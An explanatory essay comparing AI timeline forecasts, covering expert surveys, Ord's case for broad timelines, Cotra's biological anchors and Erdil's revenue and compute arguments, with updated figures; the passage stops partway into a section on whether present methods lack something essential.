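# Arguments for and against longer AI timelines: will transformative AI wait until the 2030s or 2040s?

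## What the forecasts predict and how far apart they are

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a particular milestone. The most important milestone for planning is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Many people instead talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work, though almost every forecaster defines AGI a little differently.

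Forecasters disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI would probably overtake human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Six months earlier, a panel of experts had put a broader milestone at about 2050. Part of that gap is real disagreement about how AI progress works, and part comes from how people word the question and report the answer.

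A full AI timeline gives a probability for every date. *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from earlier in 2026 by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, reproduces one from Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading proponent of early dates. It forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on the milestone arriving by then. His median, the year by which he thought it as likely as not, was 2030, so a journalist could correctly report either year as his date. He also gave at least a 10% chance that it would not arrive by 2050. The distribution rises steeply and falls slowly because such AI cannot arrive before today but can arrive arbitrarily late.

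### The milestones in order of difficulty

The easiest of the common milestones concern work inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, calls the first one Automated Coder. A leading AI company reaches it when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The project's next milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher, comes when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues expect this milestone in 2027.

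Office work in general is harder to automate, since it covers thousands of jobs that AI companies know less well than their own. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In 2023, Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, used a stricter threshold and asked when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Going from 90% to 99% may add years if the last few jobs are the hardest to automate.

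Harder again is all labour, physical work included. A machine that drafts contracts perfectly still cannot wire a house.

The last step is a visible change in the economy, which requires firms to put capable AI systems to use. Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts under three years and a 50% chance that it lasts under ten. Ord sees a further delay before that, while AI systems gain experience. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2026, he compared a new superintelligent system to a brilliant new graduate, who would win any entry-level job but lacks the experience to run Apple. He thought the missing experience could take from six months to 20 years to acquire, depending on the job.

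The milestones may not arrive in this order. Ord's threshold for transformative AI is a system that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that at least doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. Such a system might exist before robots can do every manual job. People also disagree about the gaps between milestones. One person might expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and a transformed economy in 2040, while someone who thinks automated research will speed up further research expects the later milestones to follow within a year or two. Comparing a forecast of 2027 with one of 2050 therefore overstates the disagreement unless both refer to the same milestone.

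### Effective compute

Some forecasters use a model of computing power to predict when these milestones will be reached. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that makes it possible to achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year.

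Suppose a company trained its best model in the reference year with 10^25 operations. Two years later it uses 10^26, and better methods let each operation achieve as much as four did before. Its effective compute is then 4 × 10^26, forty times the starting level, although it used only ten times as many operations.

Suppose a forecaster believes that automated coding needs a further thousandfold increase in effective compute. The milestone is three years away if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a little over six years away if growth slows to threefold a year. A second forecaster, who thinks the milestone needs a millionfold increase, gets six years at the fast rate and between twelve and thirteen at the slow one. Two people who use the same formula and agree about everything that has happened so far can therefore make forecasts almost a decade apart.

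The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses two kinds of evidence, revenue and uplift (the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work), to estimate how much effective compute Automated Coder requires, then takes a weighted mixture of the results. This requirement is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation because nobody can measure it before a system meets it. The group's model also lets the growth rate change as AI takes over more of the research.

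### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks many informed people. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

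The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Its inference cost, the cost of running it, is at most five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

The cost condition excludes a system that needs a hundred lawyers' salaries' worth of computing power to do one lawyer's work. It is still lenient, since AI that costs four times as much as a person would pass. Confusingly, a footnote in the same announcement describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which requires more skill and possibly less breadth.

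The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' even odds by 2050 are conditional on "assuming that it does". Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds somewhere in the late 2050s, later than the headline year. These figures are only approximate, because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same person.

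The institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists will *agree* that AGI exists, and when. Forecasting organisations like such questions because someone can eventually score them, whereas there is no agreed judge of whether AGI exists. But the answer mixes a belief about AI with a belief about other panellists. Someone who thinks experts will be slow to concede that AGI exists should give a later date than the one on which they expect AGI to arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* also describes a three-year project, so a panel vote in 2050 is hypothetical.

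*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous forum writer titotal, argues that respondents probably misread an earlier question of this type as a plain question about progress. The institute reworded its report to match what it had asked, but maintained that the main findings stood. If titotal is right about how people read such questions, the Wave 8 dates may be closer to plain forecasts than the wording implies, though the published medians are not enough to tell.

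In the same wave, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's scale, where Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts on average gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, compared with the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that their other answers imply. One figure is a mean and the other a median, and a few very high answers can raise a mean without moving the median, which may explain much of the difference. Still, the impact forecasts belong in any argument that cites LEAP as evidence that transformative AI will wait until mid-century.

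The panel's near-term forecasts soon looked too low. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an AI can complete with a given success rate, based on the time a human expert would need. It calls this the AI's time horizon. Experts expected the best 80% time horizon on software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the poll was still open, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

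### Surveys of AI researchers, and what wording does to them

The Berkeley research group AI Impacts runs the longest-running series of surveys of AI researchers, with four rounds since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent got one of two versions of the central question, chosen at random.

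One group forecast high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other forecast the full automation of labour, which occurs when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The first group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, while the second group's gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.

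This is logically very odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the first group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The second group first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the occupation hardest to automate will plausibly give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

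The gap has appeared in every round. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures below for that round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

| Survey round | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
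| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates in both columns have moved much earlier since 2022. But in every round, the gap between the answers to the two wordings has been larger than the change in either answer over eight years.

A subtler change of wording also affects the forecasts. In 2023, half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while the rest gave probabilities for fixed years. For the "every task" question, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the raw answers and found a starker difference in the question about occupations. The median respondent who named years put a 50% chance 70 years away, which might suggest a fair chance within 50 years, but the median respondent who gave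 probabilities put the chance within 50 years at 10%.

Adamczewski dealt with this by pooling the two questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He advises people to quote the range without the middle year. He is only moderately confident in the pooling, and rightly so, because it produces a compromise between two answers that cannot both be right. More usefully, he shows how widely the experts disagree. The middle half of them put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

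*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, and 10% in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds that the invitations hid the topic and that the organisers paid respondents to widen participation. She does report small biases because some groups responded less often than others, but the one she connects with dates makes the forecasts later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect high-level machine intelligence sooner than others and were less likely to respond. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. Grace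 calls the forecasts rough estimates.

Median forecasts from different surveys don't always put harder milestones later. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of 2042 for AI that can do every task more cheaply than a human. In spring 2026, the LEAP experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, a much easier milestone because LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows up to five times the human cost. The two surveys polled different people, and LEAP's requirement of majority agreement may add some years to its date.

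When AGI is defined loosely, some researchers think it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI exists now and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and the definition sets no condition on cost or on the share of jobs. Without those conditions, the typical answer moves from mid-century to the end of this decade.

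### Ord's case for broad timelines

In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord thinks it is a mistake to sort people into short and long timelines, and he advises onlookers to hold a probability distribution wide enough to cover both forecasts rather than side with either.

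Ord gives two reasons. First, well-informed people with evidence from different fields still disagree after years of argument. To hold a narrow range, a person must think it very unlikely that the others understand the question better, and Ord sees no good grounds for that confidence. Second, the experts are much less certain than their reputations suggest. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each drew a curve for when AI would replace 99% of remote jobs. The curves had the same lopsided shape, stretched over different lengths of time, and they overlapped a good deal. Ord suggests that an average of the three would make a decent forecast.

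*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that about half of the total variation in forecasts from the panel's first waves comes from uncertainty within each expert's own answers, and the other half from disagreement between experts.

One person's forecast can be broad enough that both 2030 and 2045 are plausible. Alexander, for example, gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so he thinks it is as likely to arrive after 2045 as by 2027.

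People can arrive at such a curve by being unsure which of two theories is true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gives equal credence to two views. On the first, AI research soon speeds itself up, and AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 95% chance by 2045. On the second, progress runs into obstacles, and the chances are 5% and 45%. Averaging them gives 32.5% by 2030 and 70% by 2045, with a median around 2037. Reporting only that median would hide that this person is split between a view whose median is before 2030 and one whose median is after 2045.

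Ord makes this complaint about single-number forecasts. He says an official who is told "four years" hears "between three and five". Kokotajlo's curve implied a 28% chance of the milestone in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. On that curve, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Some public disputes about timelines may not even be real disagreements. If one person says that AI could transform the world within a few years and another says that ten to twenty years is more likely, both are correct on Ord's own distribution. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that he still held to 2038 but could not rule out nine months.

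Ord's argument is weakest where it infers a broad distribution from disagreement. Giving everyone's view similar weight makes sense if everyone has been about equally reliable, but Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they have not been, and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. New evidence can also narrow a distribution quickly. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues all thought 2027 likely. The width of a distribution also doesn't determine its centre, so someone could accept all of Ord's advice and still centre theirs on 2031 or on 2060.

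## Calculations that put transformative AI in the 2040s or later

Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each published the calculations behind their forecasts, which makes the forecasts easier to test than survey answers. In 2020, Cotra estimated that developers would first be able to afford enough computing power to train a transformative model around 2050. In April 2025, Erdil extrapolated the AI industry's revenue and chip supply and got a median of about 2045 for the automation of remote work. Newer data are now available for several of the inputs they used.

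### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra was then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies were running. To answer, she needed to know how many operations the training would take with 2020 methods and when someone could pay for them.

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation it took to produce the brain. The estimate depends on what counts as the brain's training. Epoch AI's 2022 visual guide sets out the six estimates she used, which she called biological anchors.

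Cotra based her lowest anchor on the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. She thought the raw figure was too low, partly because engineers seldom match nature's efficiency, and settled on a median of 10^28 operations. She based the highest on all the computation performed by nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any moment, each computing as much as a nematode worm, and got 10^41 operations. This treats evolution as a search that eventually found the human brain, but it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. The two anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, and Cotra gave them a combined weight of only 15%.

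Cotra gave 65% of the weight to three anchors based on neural networks. She assumed that a transformative model would do about as many operations per "subjective second" as the brain does per second. A subjective second is the time the model needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words. She then estimated the network's size from the usual ratio between a network's operations and its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and used that size to estimate how many training examples it would need.

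Cotra also had to decide how long each example must be. She called this the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model learning to predict the next word, but might take months for one learning to run a company. Cotra considered horizons from one subjective second to a billion (about 32 years) and described the horizon length as the largest uncertainty in her report. The requirement was about 10^32 operations for short horizons, 3 × 10^34 for medium ones and 10^37 for long ones.

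For the sixth anchor, she set the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome and got 10^33. She gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

Cotra projected three trends from 2025 onwards. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed. Together, these trends would increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year.

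A crude version of the calculation gives nearly the same answer as the full one. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. The medium-horizon anchor, in the middle of Cotra's weighted list, requires 300 billion times as many. At 2.5-fold growth a year, closing that gap takes 29 years, which gives 2049. In the full version, Cotra weighted every anchor, assumed faster growth before 2025 and capped growth later. She got an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she announced the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra described her estimates as "very much in flux".

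These are strictly the chances that someone could afford to train a transformative model. Cotra thought the near-term figures were too high as forecasts of transformative AI itself, because regulation or an unforeseen obstacle could delay a model even if a company could afford to train it. She thought the long-term figures were too low, because by then researchers would probably have found ways to build it other than scaling up 2020 methods.

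Tom Davidson's 2023 revision accounts for the research that AI systems short of AGI can do toward building it, which Cotra had left out. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he estimates that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. As AI systems advance from that level toward AGI, they take over more of the research, so progress speeds up. This change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

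### Which inputs were too low

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) applies the comparison to Cotra's report as well. Cotra and Davidson had come close on the growth of spending and the price of computation, but had ignored that companies would run each training job for longer. Their large mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year. In Epoch AI's data, it was about 200% a year, so a given capability needed only a third as many operations as the year before. Actual computing power grew 3.6-fold a year, and effective compute, which also counts algorithmic progress, grew 10.7-fold.

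Cotra had taken her figure mainly from a paper by Hernandez and Brown. They found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, with about 44 times fewer operations, a halving roughly every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she expected progress to be faster on a narrow benchmark than towards a transformative model. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. But even a 16-month halving time implies an efficiency gain of only 68% a year, so most of the error came from the paper. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few gains left to find, while frontier models still had much room to improve.

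The table applies both growth rates to each anchor, starting from GPT-3 in 2020. It leaves out Cotra's faster growth before 2025 and her later caps, so the dates are rough.

| Anchor | Operations needed, 2020 methods | Weight | Year at 2.5-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2045 | 2030 |
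| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2065 | 2037 |

At the growth rate of 2020 to 2025, the medium-horizon date comes 18 years earlier, and even the evolution anchor gives a date before 2040. The lifetime anchor has probably failed already, since developers passed 10^28 around 2025 without transforming the world. Cotra's method now puts transformative AI in the 2040s only if growth falls sharply. If growth had dropped to 2.5-fold in 2026, the medium-horizon date would be about 2039.

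The faster growth rate compounds the gains from algorithms every year, which assumes that an improvement found on today's models would save as much computing power on a transformative one. Erdil doubts this. He says that most important software innovations seem to work only at large scale and do little for small models, so slower growth in computing power would slow algorithmic progress too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected Cotra's whole approach and expected AI sooner, as Alexander recounts in his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method could still set limits on the date. In his view, training one gigantic model is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the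 year in which it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit. On that reading, the corrected growth rate makes Cotra's method an argument against very late dates.

By 2022 Cotra had changed her own median forecast to about 2040. In early 2026, by then at METR, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts she had made that January already looked "much too conservative".

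### Erdil's revenue calculation

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, looks at what customers pay for AI rather than how much computing power a transformative model needs. He points out that no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, so anyone who extends a trend must first choose one. Extending the trend in labour's share of the American economy would give a date a century or more away. Impressions of how clever AI has become give early dates, but nobody knows how clever a system must be to do a whole job. Erdil chose the revenue of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, which publishes accounts every quarter and sells to both AI developers and large technology companies.

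He then estimated the revenue that would correspond to full automation. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so he multiplied by four to get about $30 trillion. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

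When Erdil wrote, Nvidia's annualized sales were about $157 billion, based on its most recent quarter, which ended in January 2025. Reaching $20 trillion would take seven doublings, or seven years at one doubling a year, which is close to the seven or eight years Erdil read from his own chart.

Erdil did not expect growth to stay that fast. Nvidia's annualised revenue had been rising by about $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, which is linear rather than exponential growth. He also cited the precedent of internet companies, whose combined revenue roughly doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Their growth slowed tenfold after the dotcom boom, and Erdil counts at most two doublings since 2000 after adjusting for inflation. He therefore assumed a path between linear and exponential growth, with the growth rate falling by about 30% with each doubling.

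On that path, each doubling takes about 1.43 (1/0.7) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes 1.4 years, then 2.0, 2.9, 4.2, 6.0 and 8.5. The seven doublings take 26 years in total, and the last two account for more than half of that.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years from $157 billion to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
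| 25% | 19 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (a straight line) | 127 |

Erdil writes that his conclusion does not depend on the exact figure of 30%, because any slowdown on top of the exponential trend would produce multi-decade timelines. This does not match the table, where a 10% slowdown adds only three years and a 20% slowdown gives a date around 2040. A timeline of two decades or more requires growth to fall by at least a quarter with every doubling.

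The slowdown also makes uncertainty about the $20 trillion threshold matter more. Raising the threshold to $40 trillion would delay the date by a year with steady doubling, but by 12 years if growth falls by 30% with each doubling.

Erdil accepted that he might be wrong about the slowdown and gave about a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years. He thought this was unlikely to happen much sooner, partly because he doubted that AI could speed up its own development before it had automated much of the economy.

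### Nvidia's revenue since April 2025

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia's sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026 were equivalent to about $463 billion a year. That is almost three times the level Erdil started from.

That total is clearly above the roughly $300 billion the straight line would have reached by now, but it does not settle the argument. Doubling every year would have produced about $530 billion, and Erdil's slowing path about $450 billion. Over the 21 months as a whole, Nvidia has stayed closer to Erdil's path than to steady doubling.

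However, the pattern of growth within those months counts against him. NVIDIA (2025) reported that sales in the quarter to October 2025 were 62% higher than a year before. If growth fell by 30% with each doubling, the rate should have dropped to about 40% by the time sales doubled again. Sales had doubled by the quarter to October 2026, but the growth rate had risen to 103%. Growth was similar in the previous quarter, at 106% in the year to July (NVIDIA, 2026). Higher mark-ups explain almost none of this growth, because the gross margin rose only from 73.4% to 74.8% between the two October quarters.

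From $463 billion, Nvidia needs about 5.4 more doublings to reach $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would get there in early 2032, the same date as before. If its growth rate instead falls by 30% with each doubling, starting from today's rate, it would take another 14 years, until around 2041. That is ten years earlier than the same rule gave when applied from January 2025. Erdil could reply that one year of acceleration doesn't justify restarting the calculation, and that the internet companies also grew very quickly just before their growth stopped. Their revenue was $800 billion a year by then, so Nvidia is still smaller than they were when their boom ended.

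Demand has also spread beyond the largest cloud companies. Nvidia's data-centre sales to those companies rose 71% over the year, while sales to smaller AI cloud providers, industry and other businesses rose 195% and now make up 44% of the data-centre total. Nvidia expects growth to continue. It has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, with $203 billion of that due in its next financial year. These commitments are evidence of the sales Nvidia expects, not of customer orders.

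### Whether revenue is the right trend

Nvidia's revenue is easy to measure, but it reflects what companies spend on chips in the hope of future income. If AI does very little work with those chips, the spending would eventually collapse. A model might also become able to do most remote jobs several years before employers reorganise to use it, so the revenue would come after the capability. Erdil's calculation therefore comes closer to forecasting when AI will replace remote workers than when it could. Alexander's "diffusion gap" is the time between those two dates.

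Nvidia's sales are also only part of what customers pay for AI. Data centres need buildings and electricity, and the companies that run the models want a profit. If customers paid $20 trillion a year for AI workers, Nvidia would receive less than that, so a threshold for Nvidia's sales alone should be lower.

The larger problem is the assumption that AI will earn as much as the people it replaces. Technologies that take over a job usually do it for less. If AI could do all remote work for a tenth of the present wage bill, the threshold would be $2 trillion, and Nvidia would need only about two more doublings. Customers would probably buy more work at the lower price, which would push the figure back up, but nobody knows how far. To defend $20 trillion, Erdil has to show that AI labour will cost about as much as human labour when it can first do these jobs.

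The AI Futures Project also uses revenue but reaches much earlier dates. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* relates the leading AI developer's revenue, rather than Nvidia's, to a measure of AI capability, and extends the relationship to the level at which the forecasters expect Automated Coder. They assume this revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year, whereas Erdil starts from about twofold growth, and their milestone concerns a single occupation. They acknowledge that the method omits other influences on revenue, such as profit margins and the share of computing power a developer devotes to serving customers. Using revenue doesn't in itself favour late dates, because the result depends mostly on which company's revenue and which threshold the forecaster chooses.

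### Computing power and human brains

Erdil's case for expensive AI labour begins with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines beat people most easily at the tasks people find hardest. This is because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years improving the brain at seeing, moving and coping with messy surroundings, and almost none improving it at arithmetic. Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than humans at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does.

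Erdil expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI moves to tasks that brains do well. Reasoning models and agents already write long chains of intermediate text before each answer or action, which uses far more computing power than a direct reply. AI also still needs more examples than a person to learn the same thing. Erdil therefore infers that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. He takes the date when AI chips can match the computing power of all human brains as a natural default.

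Erdil projects that in 2045, if chips keep improving at their present pace, a dollar will buy 3 × 10^20 operations. Spending of $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10^33 operations a year, or about 10^26 a second. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, so eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10^24, and AI would have roughly twelve times as much computing power. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, equal to only four million brains on the same estimate.

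Much of the delay in Erdil's estimate comes from the margin he adds above parity with all human brains. Customers spent roughly $100 billion on Nvidia chips in 2024, so running those chips for a year gives about 1.3 × 10^18 operations per dollar. To reach Erdil's figure by 2045, price-performance must double every two and a half years, the pace Cotra assumed. At that pace, $10 trillion a year would buy enough computation to match all human brains by about 2036, nine years before Erdil's date. He keeps the margin because he thinks $10 trillion is a generous budget and doesn't know whether AI software will be more or less efficient than the brain.

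Spending has grown much faster than this projection. Rising from $100 billion in 2024 to $10 trillion in 2045 requires growth of about 25% a year, but Nvidia's data-centre sales have already reached an annual rate of $430 billion. Growth of about 40% a year from that level would reach $10 trillion by 2036.

Chips seem to be improving at least as fast as Erdil assumed, though the evidence is indirect. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Nvidia's sales have taken about 13 months to double since early 2025, which suggests that the computing power a dollar buys doubles in well under two and a half years. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Nvidia's revenue excludes its competitors' sales and the two trends cover different periods. Nvidia also said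 in 2025 that its Blackwell chips produced ten times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation when running models, but that is the company's own figure and concerns electricity rather than price.

If capacity kept doubling every seven months from the end of 2024, it would match all human brains combined in mid-2031 and reach Erdil's 10^26 two years later. The estimate of 10^15 operations per brain could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. Each factor of ten moves the date by only two years at that growth rate, but by much more if growth is slower.

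AI also probably does not need to match the computing power of every brain on Earth to replace remote workers. Most people do other jobs or none, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If a billion people did remote work full time, their brains would do about a thirty-fifth of humanity's total computation while at work. At the recent growth rate, AI chips would pass that level in 2028, though in practice it would take longer because companies also use chips for training and rarely get the full rated speed from them. Even so, Erdil's default assumes far more computing power than his own premise requires.

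Erdil grants that AI has two further advantages, since a company can train a model once and run any number of copies, and can use scarce chips to replace the most productive workers first. But he argues that AI already had these advantages in 2025 and had not become especially productive. The world then had computing power equal to a few million Nvidia H100 chips, and the AI industry earned perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, or about $10,000 per chip. That was close to the world's economic output per person, and it had not risen since ChatGPT launched in 2022, even though models had become much more capable. He did not expect revenue per chip to rise dramatically before broad automation, and would not have been surprised if it fell.

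This was Erdil's best evidence, because it measures what AI earned from each chip instead of relying on a guess about the brain's computing power. It has probably weakened since. The AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, while world computing capacity has grown a little over threefold a year. A single company can grow by taking customers from its rivals, so this doesn't prove that the whole industry earns more from each chip. But if the industry does now earn much more per chip than it did in 2025, we can infer little about when AI can replace remote workers from the date at which it matches human brains in raw computing power.

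### What Erdil and his colleagues say now

Erdil gives a late date even though he believes AI can do people's jobs. Fortune reported that he, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize in 2025 after working at Epoch AI. The company builds simulated workplaces and training data with the stated aim of automating the whole economy. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) calls the automation of all human labour inevitable. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi argues that they are wrong to think AGI is relatively far off, but that their decision to start such a company follows naturally from that belief.

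FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked how the forecasts of 15 people and organisations, including Erdil and Besiroglu, had changed by April 2026. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, but Besiroglu did not. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

In 2026, Besiroglu still expected gradual change. He predicted that AI would keep taking over knowledge workers' tasks over the next one to five years without drastic acceleration, and would automate most work in the American economy within one to three decades. That would put the automation of most work between 2036 and 2056, with Erdil's date of 2045 near the middle.

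## The case that present methods still lack something essential

Many researchers think today's AI systems lack abilities that more computing power will not supply, and that the date of transformative AI therefore depends on when somebody has the right ideas. They doubt Cotra's and Erdil's forecasts, in which transformative AI follows once developers have enough computing power or customers pay enough for AI.

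The most quoted evidence of that doubt is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, ran for its report on the future of AI research. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies, according to a summary by Teun van der Weij.

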